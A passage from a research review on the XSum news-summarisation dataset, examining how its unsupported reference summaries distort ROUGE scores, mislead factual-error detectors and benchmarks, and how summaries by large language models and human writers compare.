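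The Llama models wrote their summaries from an instruction, without fine-tuning on XSum, so their errors don't come from imitating its references. The experiment therefore shows little about how training on those references affects a model, but it does show what a summariser can produce from the articles. In one test pair, the reference reports that a gang with baseball bats and a hatchet assaulted two men in Larne, County Antrim. The article mentions neither the town nor the weapons, and the checked summary says only that men were attacked on Linn Road and taken to hospital, and that the police want information.

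In another, less successful example, an article says that the footballer Pidgeley had been playing for Leatherhead and could make his "Rovers debut" on Friday, and it gives Forest Green's place in the league. The normal summary says that he now plays for Forest Green. *PrefixNLI* counts this as a hallucination, although a reader who knows that the club's full name is Forest Green Rovers would infer it. The checked summary leaves out the move, which is the news, and calls him a "Leatherhead player", which appears to be out of date. The sentence that XSum removed from the article presumably announced his transfer.

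## What the XSum references do to scores and to error detectors

Researchers use XSum's references to score models as well as to train them, and some have used the references as examples of correct summaries when training error detectors. When a reference contains details that the article does not support, a faithful summary loses points for leaving them out, and a detector trained on that reference learns to accept them.

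### The price of leaving out a year

The 16-word reference for the story about Zac Goldsmith's nomination is "Zac Goldsmith will contest the 2016 London mayoral election for the Conservatives ...". The article does not give the year. BERTS2S, the most faithful of the four models in the 2020 annotation, wrote "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election", which the article supports. Nine of its 11 words match the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is 2 × 9 / (11 + 16), or 66.7. Adding "2016" before "London" would raise the score to 71.4, while adding any other year would lower it to 64.3.

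| Summary | Words that match | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| BERTS2S, no year | 9 of 11 | 66.7 |
| With "2016" added | 10 of 12 | 71.4 |
| With "2015" added | 9 of 12 | 64.3 |

Including the right year raises the score by 4.8 points and including a wrong one lowers it by 2.4, so guessing raises the average score if the model is right more than a third of the time. London elected a mayor only twice in the years XSum covers, 2012 and 2016, so even choosing between those two at random would raise the average.

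The more unsupported details a reference contains, the more it lowers the score of a faithful summary. The reference about the Olympic boxing final has 17 words. The summary "Dusmatov won Olympic gold with victory over Colombian Martinez" keeps the supported part in the same wording but scores only 69.

These effects are large compared with the differences between systems. In the 2018 comparison, adding topics to the convolutional model raised its ROUGE-1 by 0.6. A method that stops a model from guessing can easily lower the score by more than that, as Nan's filter did and as *PrefixNLI*'s checks did on ROUGE-L.

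### How closely the scores follow human judgements

Maynez and colleagues had human judgements of every summary in their 2020 study, so they could test how well automatic measures agreed with those judgements. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a measure ranks the summaries exactly as people do and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

| Measure | Compares the summary with | Correlation with "faithful" | Correlation with "factual" |
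|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | the reference | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| BERTScore | the reference | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| Question answering | the article | 0.044 | 0.027 |
| Entailment | the article | 0.431 | 0.264 |

BERTScore here also compares summaries with the reference, so unsupported details in the reference distort it as they distort ROUGE. Both measures can misrank whole systems on faithfulness. Of the four annotated models, the Transformer trained only on XSum had the second-highest ROUGE-1 (32.3) but was the least faithful, while the pointer-generator had the lowest ROUGE-1 (30.0) but was the second most faithful.

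The references are probably not the only reason for the weak correlations. A faithful summary also scores badly if it covers a different part of the story or uses different words than the reference does. Maynez and colleagues did not repeat the calculation on only the articles with faithful references, which would have helped separate the two causes.

The question-answering measure did worst, even though it does not use the reference. One model wrote questions and answers from each summary, and another tried to answer the questions from the article. If the answers matched, the summary counted as supported. But a question based on a false summary can contain the error. One summary stated that a South Yorkshire coal mine had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The generated question was what type of mine had collapsed. The answer, "coal", was easy to find in the article, but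 the test did not check whether a mine had collapsed.

For the entailment measure, the researchers trained BERT on pairs of single sentences, then used it to classify whether each summary followed from its article. It was the best of the measures despite this mismatch between training and use, but it accepted too many summaries. It classified 38% of the pointer-generator's summaries as following from the article, while people found only 25% faithful.

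Even a perfect entailment model would accept a useless summary copied from the article, because any sentence in an article follows from that article. For example, the report of the accident near Lisbon begins "Authorities said the incident took place on Sao Joao beach", which mentions neither the plane nor the deaths. ROUGE would give this sentence a low score, but combining ROUGE with entailment still rewards guesses that happen to match the reference, because ROUGE measures overlap with the reference.

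### Detectors trained on corrupted references

An error detector can learn from examples of supported and unsupported summaries. Labeling these by hand is slow, so researchers generated them automatically. Kryściński's group used sentences from the articles as correct examples and created incorrect ones with a program that swapped names, numbers or pronouns, added "not", or inserted stray words. Goyal and Durrett used some of this data for CNN/Daily Mail and made the same kinds of change to XSum's references. In one example, a gold pendant from a field in Norfolk becomes one from Ohio. They also tried having a model paraphrase each reference and using its tenth-best paraphrase as the faulty version, since it is more likely to contain a mistake.

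On XSum, both methods treat the original reference as correct even when the article doesn't support it, which gives the detector contradictory training labels. Suppose the program changes "Uzbekistan's" to "Kazakhstan's" in the reference about the boxing final. The detector is trained to accept the first version and reject the second, but the article names neither country. The detector can tell them apart only by using outside information about the boxer or by picking up signs of tampering.

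Goyal and Durrett trained three types of detector on about 40,000 to 50,000 such examples for each dataset, then tested them on real summaries that people had judged. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of supported summaries the detector accepts and the percentage of unsupported ones it rejects. A detector that rejected everything would judge about three quarters of the XSum summaries correctly, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

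| Training examples | Tested on CNN/Daily Mail | Tested on XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with swapped or inserted words | 72–77% | 51–54% |
| References and poor paraphrases of them | 64–72% | 52–54% |
| 2,000 XSum summaries marked by people | 56% (best detector) | 66–79% |

On XSum, the detectors trained on generated examples were barely better than chance, although they were very accurate on new generated examples. Goyal and Durrett emphasise that real errors on XSum differ from the artificial ones. A summariser trained on XSum adds plausible details, whereas a program that swaps pronouns or inserts stray words makes cruder mistakes. The mislabelled references probably did harm too, but the study has no experiment that separates the two causes. Both would explain why the same methods worked much better on CNN/Daily Mail, where the examples labelled as correct were more reliable.

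Real annotations helped far more than large numbers of artificial ones. DAE reached 78.7% on XSum after training on the 2,000 annotated summaries, including which words the annotators had marked. When trained only on whether each summary contained an error, it reached 70.9%, and a simpler detector trained on the same labels reached 65.6%. The 500 test summaries came from the same annotation project, so DAE had already trained on errors by the same models.

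### Was XSum the wrong dataset to study?

The best detector trained on human annotations reached only 55.9% on CNN/Daily Mail. Errors there more often come from joining or shortening the article's sentences wrongly, so a detector that has learned to look for added details will miss many of them. A good result on XSum is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work elsewhere. Goyal and Durrett conclude that researchers must account for such differences in the kinds of errors when they collect data and design detectors.

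In *Unsupervised Token-level Hallucination Detection from Summary Generation By-products*, Marfurt and Henderson (2022) call XSum an outlier because so many of its references contain unsupported content, and they object that most of the recent work on hallucination used it anyway. They also object that many detectors check only names and noun phrases, although models make mistakes in verbs and other words as well.

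They studied BART trained on CNN/Daily Mail instead, starting with the 250 summaries that Pagnoni's group had annotated. Only 57 of the 15,700 words (0.4%) were hallucinated, and 91% of the summaries had no hallucinated words. They needed more errors to test a detector properly, so they selected 150 sentences that looked likely to contain errors. In these, 14% of the words were hallucinated.

Their detector uses information BART produces anyway while writing, namely how much of a sentence it appears to have copied from the article and how uncertain it was about each next word. They compared it with a detector that other researchers had trained on artificially altered XSum data and with a simple program that flags every word absent from the article. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which are high if a detector finds most of the hallucinated words with few false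 alarms. Flagging words at random would score about 0.004 on the first set and 0.14 on the second.

| Detector | Pagnoni's summaries | Selected sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Marfurt and Henderson's | 0.178 | 0.350 |
| Trained on XSum | 0.072 | 0.325 |
| Flags words absent from the article | 0.068 | 0.282 |

On ordinary CNN/Daily Mail summaries, the detector trained on XSum was hardly better than the word-matching program. It did relatively well on the selected sentences, but the researchers had chosen half of these because they contained many words that were not in the article, which makes them more like XSum summaries. None of the detectors found many intrinsic errors.

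The outlier argument is convincing as a warning about detectors, but XSum is not unique. Similarly harvested datasets, such as XL-Sum and XWikis, also have many unsupported references, though fewer than XSum. Maynez and colleagues chose XSum partly because one-sentence summaries are easy to annotate, and 500 of them yield hundreds of errors. Marfurt and Henderson found errors in 23 of their first 250 summaries, which were several sentences long.

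### Sorting errors by the age of the summariser

Detectors can also fail on newer summarisers. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combined nine sets of human judgements on CNN/Daily Mail and XSum summaries into a benchmark called AggreFact. It divided the summaries into three groups: those from older models such as the pointer-generator, those from early Transformers, and those from the best fine-tuned models of the time, including BART, PEGASUS and T5.

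Detectors did best on summaries from the oldest models, which made up most of the CNN/Daily Mail data. QAFactEval, a question-answering detector, had a balanced accuracy of 80% on these summaries and 62% on those from the newest models. On average, the detectors' accuracy fell by about ten points. Much of the apparent progress in detection therefore came from catching obvious errors by models that few people still used.

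XSum did not follow this pattern. QAFactEval scored 61% on the oldest models' summaries and 66% on the newest models', and other detectors varied without a clear trend. The mix of error types also changed little. About 70% of the errors on XSum were extrinsic in all three groups, which fits the view that models of any quality learn from the references to add details. These proportions are rough because annotators disagree about the boundaries between types. Two research groups even gave opposite verdicts on 98 summaries, all from XSum, and Tang and colleagues had to settle the labels themselves.

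The detectors were also bad at finding the errors XSum is best known for, unsupported noun phrases such as added names. Among summaries with only this type of error, QAFactEval caught 79% on CNN/Daily Mail but 55% on XSum. QuestEval, another question-answering detector, fell from 72% to 41%.

Part of the difficulty is that detectors usually give a score, and researchers must choose a cutoff above which a summary counts as supported. For every detector that Tang and colleagues tested, the best cutoff was higher for CNN/Daily Mail than for XSum. XSum's summaries share fewer words with their articles, so even the faithful ones get low scores. A cutoff suited to XSum will therefore miss errors on CNN/Daily Mail, and one suited to CNN/Daily Mail will reject faithful XSum summaries. When each detector had to use a single cutoff on the newest summaries, QuestEval was best on CNN/Daily Mail (70%)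 but next to last among the five trained detectors on XSum (60%). DAE was best on XSum (70%), but it had been trained on XSum annotations.

### Better artificial training data

Artificial examples can work if they do not depend on harvested references. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) started from a claim and had GPT-4 write two sentences for each fact in it, so that the fact followed only from both together. GPT-4 then wrote a document that supported the claim by including all the sentences. For the unsupported example, it wrote another document that left out one of the sentences, and a separate check confirmed that the claim no longer followed. The researchers also removed sentences from real news articles and checked which facts still had support.

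The second method removes a sentence from a news article, as was done to build XSum. *MiniCheck* also checked what the remaining text still supported, which nobody did for XSum.

They trained their best detector on only 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. Adding the new examples raised its balanced accuracy on XSum summaries from 59% to 74%. The labels agreed with the researchers' own judgements only about 80% of the time, but the way the examples were constructed mattered more. Detectors did poorly at combining facts from several sentences when they were trained on examples that GPT-4 made by simply writing a supporting document and then altering it, or by inserting errors into a correct summary.

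### XSum data in current benchmarks

The same paper introduced LLM-AggreFact, which tests detectors on many kinds of text, including search-engine answers, meeting summaries and Wikipedia claims. Its XSum part has 558 summaries, all from AggreFact's newest group, and 49% of them are unsupported. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, November 2026), which describes a system that combines several detectors, reports 29,320 test claims in the whole benchmark, so XSum supplies under 2% of them. XSum affects the ranking more than that, because the overall score is a plain average of eleven parts.

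| Detector | XSum | CNN/Daily Mail | Average of all parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAE (2021) | 59.1% | 50.8% | 64.9% |
| MiniCheck (2024) | 74.3% | 69.9% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 (2024) | 76.5% | 66.7% | 75.3% |
| GauntletScore (2026) | 75.0% | 76.5% | 79.5% |
| nimble-v4-max (2026) | 78.6% | 67.6% | 79.5% |

The first three averages cover ten parts, because the maintainers added an eleventh later. DAE's low score on XSum is partly due to the cutoff, which every detector had to set at the middle of its scoring range. When the researchers chose a cutoff for each part instead, DAE reached 67%. MiniCheck gained only half a point on XSum from this adjustment, and LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* notes that frontier language models do not benefit much from it either.

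Nimble-v4-max, which answers closed questions with a probability instead of writing text, had the best XSum score of the leading systems in November 2026. Its two-point lead over GPT-4's 2024 result is within the sampling error, which is about three and a half points either way with 558 summaries. GauntletScore combines detectors, and its strongest gain was on CNN/Daily Mail, where it beat the better of its two main component models by nine points. On XSum, that component alone did slightly better than GauntletScore.

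Current detectors would be poor filters for XSum's training data. Suppose that 77% of the references are unfaithful and that a detector correctly classifies 78.6% of the faithful references and 78.6% of the unfaithful ones. It would keep about 35% of the references, and nearly half of those would be unfaithful.

Some of the detectors' remaining errors may be errors in the labels. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and found that about 16% were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, enough to change the ranking of detectors substantially. They also found that frontier language models were among the best detectors when the prompt included a few worked examples, a setup that earlier comparisons had often left out.

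The XSum summaries in LLM-AggreFact were written by models such as BART and PEGASUS, which had learned to imitate the BBC's opening sentences. The maintainers' description of their data as coming from strong language models does not fit these summaries. A detector's score on them does not show how well it would find errors made by a model that never trained on XSum.

*FaithBench* is a test of that kind, with 750 summaries written by large language models. XSum contributes only articles, through the 2020 annotation set, which supplied 27% of the passages in the collection the researchers drew from. The best detector, RAGAS running on GPT-4o, had a balanced accuracy of 62%, and the three MiniCheck models scored between 50% and 55%. These figures understate how well detectors do on ordinary summaries, because the benchmark consists of cases that are hard for them. In most of their mistakes,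 the detectors missed a clear hallucination. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini did better than GPT-4o, with up to 61%, but all four OpenAI models did worse when the prompt asked them to reason step by step.

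## How XSum references compare with summaries by large language models

By 2022, language models could summarise a news article on request. OpenAI's GPT-3 could do this reliably after instruction tuning, which is further training on many kinds of requests. Researchers call such summaries zero-shot because the model sees no examples of the task. These summaries allowed a comparison that earlier experiments on XSum lacked, with a strong summariser that, as far as researchers knew, had not learned from XSum's references.

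### Which summaries readers preferred

In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) compared an instruction-tuned GPT-3 with two models trained on XSum, BRIO and T0. BRIO was a fine-tuned summariser with the best ROUGE scores of the time. T0 was trained on many tasks phrased as instructions, including summarising XSum articles.

The researchers collected 100 BBC articles from the spring of 2022, so that GPT-3 could not have seen them in training, and had all three models summarize each one in a sentence. Sixty UK residents judged the summaries, with three people assigned to each article. They picked the best and worst according to what they would want to see when browsing the web, and could choose more than one. The table shows how often a majority chose each model.

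| Model | Training on XSum | Voted best | Voted worst | Words per summary | Novel words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | none known | 57% | 15% | 27.7 | 16% |
| T0 | one task among many | 30% | 29% | 20.0 | 26% |
| BRIO | fine-tuned on XSum | 20% | 56% | 20.2 | 25% |

People who voted BRIO's summary the worst often complained of misleading or incorrect information. But the vote measured preference, not faithfulness, and GPT-3's summaries were over a third longer, which may have won them votes. GPT-3 also copied more of the article's words.

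BRIO was also at a disadvantage because it had been trained on articles without their opening sentences, while the new articles were complete. For about 30% of them it produced useless output, such as "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus". The researchers replaced these outputs with another of BRIO's candidates or, if none was better, deleted the article's first sentence and ran the model again. They note that deleting the sentence often led to factual errors.

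GPT-3's summaries also received the most votes for best on 100 CNN articles, with 58%. A version of BRIO trained on CNN/Daily Mail came second with 36%, and it received only 24% of the votes for worst. Goyal and colleagues concluded that XSum is largely unsuitable for training a summariser for real use.

### How people rated the references

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, had people rate the reference summaries along with summaries by ten large language models and two fine-tuned models. They used 100 articles each from the validation sets of XSum and CNN/Daily Mail. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether each summary was faithful and rated its relevance from 1 to 5. "Davinci" and "Ada" are OpenAI's names for the largest and smallest instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3 in the study.

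| Summaries | XSum: faithful | XSum: relevance | CNN/Daily Mail: faithful | CNN/Daily Mail: relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 37% | 3.00 | 84% | 3.94 |
| PEGASUS, fine-tuned | 57% | 3.85 | 97% | 4.38 |
| BRIO, fine-tuned | 58% | 3.89 | 94% | 4.40 |
| Ada, zero-shot | 81% | 3.87 | 88% | 4.26 |
| Davinci, zero-shot | 97% | 4.28 | 99% | 4.60 |

On XSum, the references did worse than all four models in the table on both criteria. Their low relevance ratings may partly be another effect of the missing information, since a detail that is absent from the article can seem irrelevant to a rater, though it would not have seemed so to readers of the original BBC page.

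Most of PEGASUS's errors on XSum more likely come from what it learned from the references than from the articles' missing opening sentences. The fine-tuning experiments left open the possibility that these omissions make the articles hard for any model to summarise correctly. In the ratings, however, Davinci's summaries were only two percentage points less faithful on XSum than on CNN/Daily Mail, even though it apparently received the same incomplete articles. For PEGASUS, the difference was 40 points. A model can therefore summarise XSum's articles faithfully without their opening sentences.

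Davinci's much larger size cannot fully explain why it did better than PEGASUS on XSum, because Ada, with an estimated 350 million parameters, also did far better. Copying more from the articles may have helped both OpenAI models. Zhang and colleagues did not measure copying in these one-sentence summaries, but GPT-3 did copy more than BRIO in the test on BBC articles from 2022.

### Why five examples lowered faithfulness

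A user can put a few examples into the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. The model tends to follow their pattern, though its parameters stay the same. Zhang and colleagues tried this with five articles and their references from each dataset's training set. The table gives the share of faithful summaries for the five models they tested both with and without examples.

| Model | XSum: no examples | XSum: five examples | CNN/Daily Mail: no examples | CNN/Daily Mail: five examples |
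|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | 77% | 75% | 29% | 97% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 80% | 69% | 76% | 99% |
| Ada | 81% | 63% | 88% | 84% |
| Curie | 96% | 85% | 97% | 96% |
| Davinci | 97% | 77% | 99% | 98% |

The first two models had no instruction tuning and often failed to follow the request, so examples from CNN/Daily Mail helped them a great deal. The other three could already follow it, and those examples hardly changed their faithfulness. XSum's examples made all five models less faithful. Davinci's coherence score rose at the same time, from 4.41 to 4.83 out of 5, so the examples had not simply made its summaries worse overall.

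A likely explanation is that the examples serve as a description of the task. If a reference gives a first name or a town that its article lacks, the example can lead the model to include such details in its own summary, where it has to make them up. As in likelihood training, the examples can show that adding facts is allowed, but five are too few to teach the model many facts about British footballers or politicians.

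The choice of examples may have exaggerated the effect. To save space, the researchers used articles of only 50 to 150 tokens, and very short BBC articles seem to have the worst-supported references. XSum's examples also encourage abstractive wording, which can itself cause errors. The researchers did not run a test with the same five references corrected so that the articles supported them, which would have separated the effect of unsupported references from that of abstractive wording.

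### Summaries written for the purpose

To find out how well people can summarise these articles, Zhang and colleagues hired six freelance writers. The researchers chose 50 articles from each dataset and had three writers summarise each one in about 50 words, as if for a newsletter. The writers got the BBC articles with the opening sentences restored. They earned $4 per summary, which took an estimated 12 to 15 minutes.

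Mechanical Turk workers rated 93% of a sample of these summaries, drawn from both datasets, as faithful. XSum's own references had scored 37%, and the other dataset's had scored 84%. XSum's references therefore scored low because of how the dataset was made, not because human summaries are generally weak.

The freelancers also paraphrased a lot without being told to. About 19% of their words did not appear in the article, compared with 8% in Davinci's summaries of the same length. Copied passages averaged two words in the freelancers' summaries and 12 in Davinci's. So people can reword an article and remain faithful to it, although the share of novel words in XSum's references is about twice as high as in the freelancers' summaries.

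Six people then compared 100 pairs of summaries, each with one by a freelancer and one by Davinci, without knowing which was which. Overall they liked both equally, but they hardly agreed with one another (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07, where 0 means chance-level agreement). One of them, who had written abstractive summaries for the study, still preferred Davinci's more extractive ones 57% of the time.

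### ROUGE reversed the ranking

On 500 articles from XSum's test set, BRIO scored 49.7 on ROUGE-1, T0 scored 44.2 and GPT-3 scored 28.8. Goyal and colleagues had found the opposite order when they asked readers about summaries of newer BBC articles. GPT-3's score is also slightly below the 29.7 of the 2018 pointer-generator, even though later annotators found errors in nearly all of that model's summaries.

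T0's scores depended heavily on whether it had trained on a dataset's references. It outscored GPT-3 on CNN, Daily Mail and XSum, which were all in its training data. GPT-3 scored higher on Newsroom, which was not, with a ROUGE-1 of 27.4 to T0's 25.6.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether ROUGE-L ranks systems as people do. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. For faithfulness, tau was 0.54 on CNN/Daily Mail and −0.27 on XSum, so on XSum the more faithful systems tended to get lower ROUGE-L scores. When the researchers replaced XSum's references with the freelancers' summaries, the correlation became clearly positive.

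Even among fine-tuned models, a higher ROUGE score can come with more unsupported names. Srivastava, Bhat and Pedanekar (2023), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, used a program to check whether each name, date and number in a summary appeared in its article. They divided each model's XSum summaries into four equal groups by ROUGE-L score. The figures below are the averages over the four groups, along with the results for the lowest- and highest-scoring groups.

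| XSum summaries | ROUGE-L | Names, dates and numbers missing from the article | Lowest-scoring quarter | Highest-scoring quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 37.3 | 40% | 37% | 45% |
| PEGASUS | 39.3 | 42% | 35% | 48% |
| BRIO | 40.4 | 45% | 40% | 50% |
| References | – | 49% | 46% | 53% |

The references are grouped by BRIO's scores. Models that scored better wrote summaries with more details missing from the article, and each model's higher-scoring summaries also contained more of them. On CNN/Daily Mail, the share of such details fell from the lowest- to the highest-scoring quarter for all three models. We would expect this pattern if correct guesses earn points on XSum. But the program only matches words, so some of these details may be in the article in another form.

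Srivastava and colleagues called for new reference summaries. The freelancers' summaries meet part of that need, but they cover only 50 XSum articles, which is enough to check a metric but far too few to train a model.

### Do models prefer a corrected reference?

*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* corrected 500 XSum references by hand for a benchmark called FIB. One of them is about a crashed car that two cyclists found in Staffordshire. The original reference says that a five-year-old girl was in the car with her dead father and that it had been in a ditch for some time. The article does not support those details, although it mentions an injured girl and a 25-year-old man. The corrected version, "A girl has been found in a crashed car," is faithful but leaves out the man. Corrected references are useful for testing whether a model recognises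 unsupported content, but they are not necessarily good summaries.

FIB does not ask a model to write anything. It measures which of two given summaries the model finds more probable, after allowing for how probable each one is without the article. For a summary with the tokens s₁ to s_T and an article D, the score is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log P(s_t\mid s_{<t},D)-\log P(s_t\mid s_{<t})\Big]$$

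A summary scores high if the language model assigns it a much higher probability with the article than without it. The main test paired corrected references with 3,124 faulty summaries by seven models fine-tuned on XSum. The language model BLOOM gave the corrected reference the higher score in 72% of pairs, and Meta's OPT-175B did so in 75%.

Another test used the uncorrected references as the alternatives. The table shows how often each model preferred the corrected version, first by FIB's score and then, in the last column, by the average log-probability given the article, without the formula's second term.

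| Model | Trained on XSum | Preferred the correction: FIB's score | Preferred the correction: plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | no | 84% | 17% |
| BLOOM | no | 85% | 27% |
| T5-LM-Adapt, largest version | no | 82% | 28% |
| FLAN-T5, largest version | yes | 59% | 22% |
| T0, largest version | yes | 30% | 15% |

The models not trained on XSum usually gave the supported version of a summary a higher FIB score than the original, while T0 usually did the opposite. The researchers suggest that T0 and FLAN-T5 did badly on the benchmark because training on XSum taught them to accept unsupported content. The comparison with T5-LM-Adapt, a model from the same family, supports this. But T0 and FLAN-T5 were also trained on many other tasks, and nobody retrained them without XSum.

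The last column is less encouraging because all five models usually gave the uncorrected reference a higher plain probability than the corrected one, and plain probability is what models normally use to generate text. This may be because the original sentences were on the BBC's website and could have been in the models' pretraining data. Among the OPT models, the largest favored the original more strongly than the smallest did, which fits this explanation but would also fit the largest model having better general knowledge of the news.

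Some instruction-tuned models, including T0 and FLAN-T5, were trained on XSum as one dataset among many. This seems to have done less damage than fine-tuning on XSum alone, since readers preferred T0's summaries of BBC articles to those of BRIO, which was fine-tuned only on XSum. Goyal and colleagues think that the other tasks helped to offset XSum's faults. They also tested a version of GPT-3 whose training data OpenAI had not published, but they knew of no standard summarisation dataset in its predecessor's training data.

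### What models train on instead

Some researchers now keep XSum's articles and discard its references. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, justify this by noting that people generally prefer summaries by language models. They had four small models summarise articles from XSum and CNN/Daily Mail and dialogues from a third dataset, then had GPT-4o mark every span that the source did not support. This produced 111,897 labelled summaries, about 33,000 of them for XSum articles. Summaries without marks became examples to imitate, and the marked spans in the others became examples of what to avoid.

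The researchers compared three ways of using the marked spans. Two lower the probability of the marked tokens directly, with the negative-likelihood and unlikelihood penalties that Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi had also tested. The third, task vector negation, works on the model's parameters. It fine-tunes one copy of the model on the faithful summaries and another on the faulty ones, and records how the parameters changed in each case. If τ₊ and τ₋ are these changes and θ₀ stands for the original parameters, the final model is

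$$\theta=\theta_0+(1-\varepsilon)\,\tau_+-\varepsilon\,\tau_-$$

so it moves towards the first copy and away from the second. With ε at 0.3, this raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on XSum articles from 0.906 to 0.935, according to AlignScore, an automatic measure of support. The lower score came from a model trained on the faithful summaries alone, so the faulty ones added something that filtering could not. On the dialogues, unlikelihood worked better for the two smallest models. No people rated the results, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish how reliable GPT-4o's marks are.

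Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, start from a summary they take to be correct and insert the errors themselves. A program finds the names in it and a language model replaces them with false ones. Another model then rewrites one or more sentences with added, unsupported details. Training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

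Here x is the article, y_w is the correct summary, and y_l is the faulty one. π is the model being trained, and π₀ is the same model before training. The function σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how far π can move from π₀. The loss falls as the correct summary becomes more probable relative to the faulty one.

In the invented report of the school fire, the preferred summary y_w might be "A fire has destroyed a school" and the rejected summary y_l "A fire has destroyed a school in Leeds". Training on this pair with DPO raises the model's probability of the version without "Leeds" relative to the version with it.

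The method helped small models most. GPT-4o split each summary into statements and checked them against the source.

| Qwen2.5 model | Supported statements: before training | Fine-tuned on correct summaries | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 72% | 73% | 77% |
| 1.5 billion | 81% | 84% | 86% |
| 3 billion | 91% | 93% | 93% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 96% | 96% |

The largest model had little room to improve. GPT-4o gave an average score of only 97% to summaries in which people had found no hallucination, so it probably rejects some statements that are fine. The gain for the smallest model is also uncertain, because its result with DPO varied by about four points and its starting score is 74% in a fuller table in the paper.

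The kind of error mattered too. The smallest model reached 71% with false names alone, 77% when a little unsupported detail was added, and 71% again when more of the summary was rewritten. Lakara and colleagues think that a heavily altered summary differs so much in style that the model learns to recognise the style instead of the errors. Error detectors trained on crudely altered XSum references had a similar problem.

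### XSum in 2025 and 2026, and current error rates

Researchers still use XSum's articles as test material. *PrefixNLI* (November 2025) kept the references only to calculate ROUGE, noting that "by construction, XSum references are not actual summaries". Benchmarks for error detectors still included summaries from XSum-trained models in November 2026. *HALoGEN* instead used 1,278 CNN/Daily Mail articles for its summarisation test.

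The studies from 2025 and 2026 also measured how often models not trained on XSum's references add unsupported content. Lower figures in the table are better.

| Study | Model | What counts | XSum articles | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | summaries with a span marked by GPT-4o | 70% | 64% (CNN/Daily Mail) |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | summaries with a span marked by GPT-4o | 25% | 17% (CNN/Daily Mail) |
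| *PrefixNLI* | Llama, 1 billion | sentences rejected by MiniCheck | 33% | 28% (CNN/Daily Mail) |
| *PrefixNLI* | Llama, 8 billion | sentences rejected by MiniCheck | 19% | 12% (CNN/Daily Mail) |
| Lakara and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | statements rejected by GPT-4o | – | 28% (RAGTruth) |
| Lakara and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | statements rejected by GPT-4o | – | 5% (RAGTruth) |

None of these figures can be compared directly with the 77% of XSum references in which annotators found unsupported content in 2020. The January 2026 figures, from Lakara's group, come from RAGTruth, a separate collection of model-generated texts. All three studies used a model as the judge, and two of them counted sentences or statements, which gives lower rates than counting whole summaries. The models tested are also small and date from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to the strongest models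 of late 2026.

Comparisons within a row are safer. Each Llama model had a higher error rate on XSum articles than on CNN/Daily Mail articles, but by a factor of 1.6 at most. In the audits of the references, XSum's error rate was about three times that of CNN/Daily Mail. The gap between the datasets is thus much smaller for models that did not learn from the references, as it was for Davinci. The remaining gap may be due to the missing opening sentences in XSum articles.
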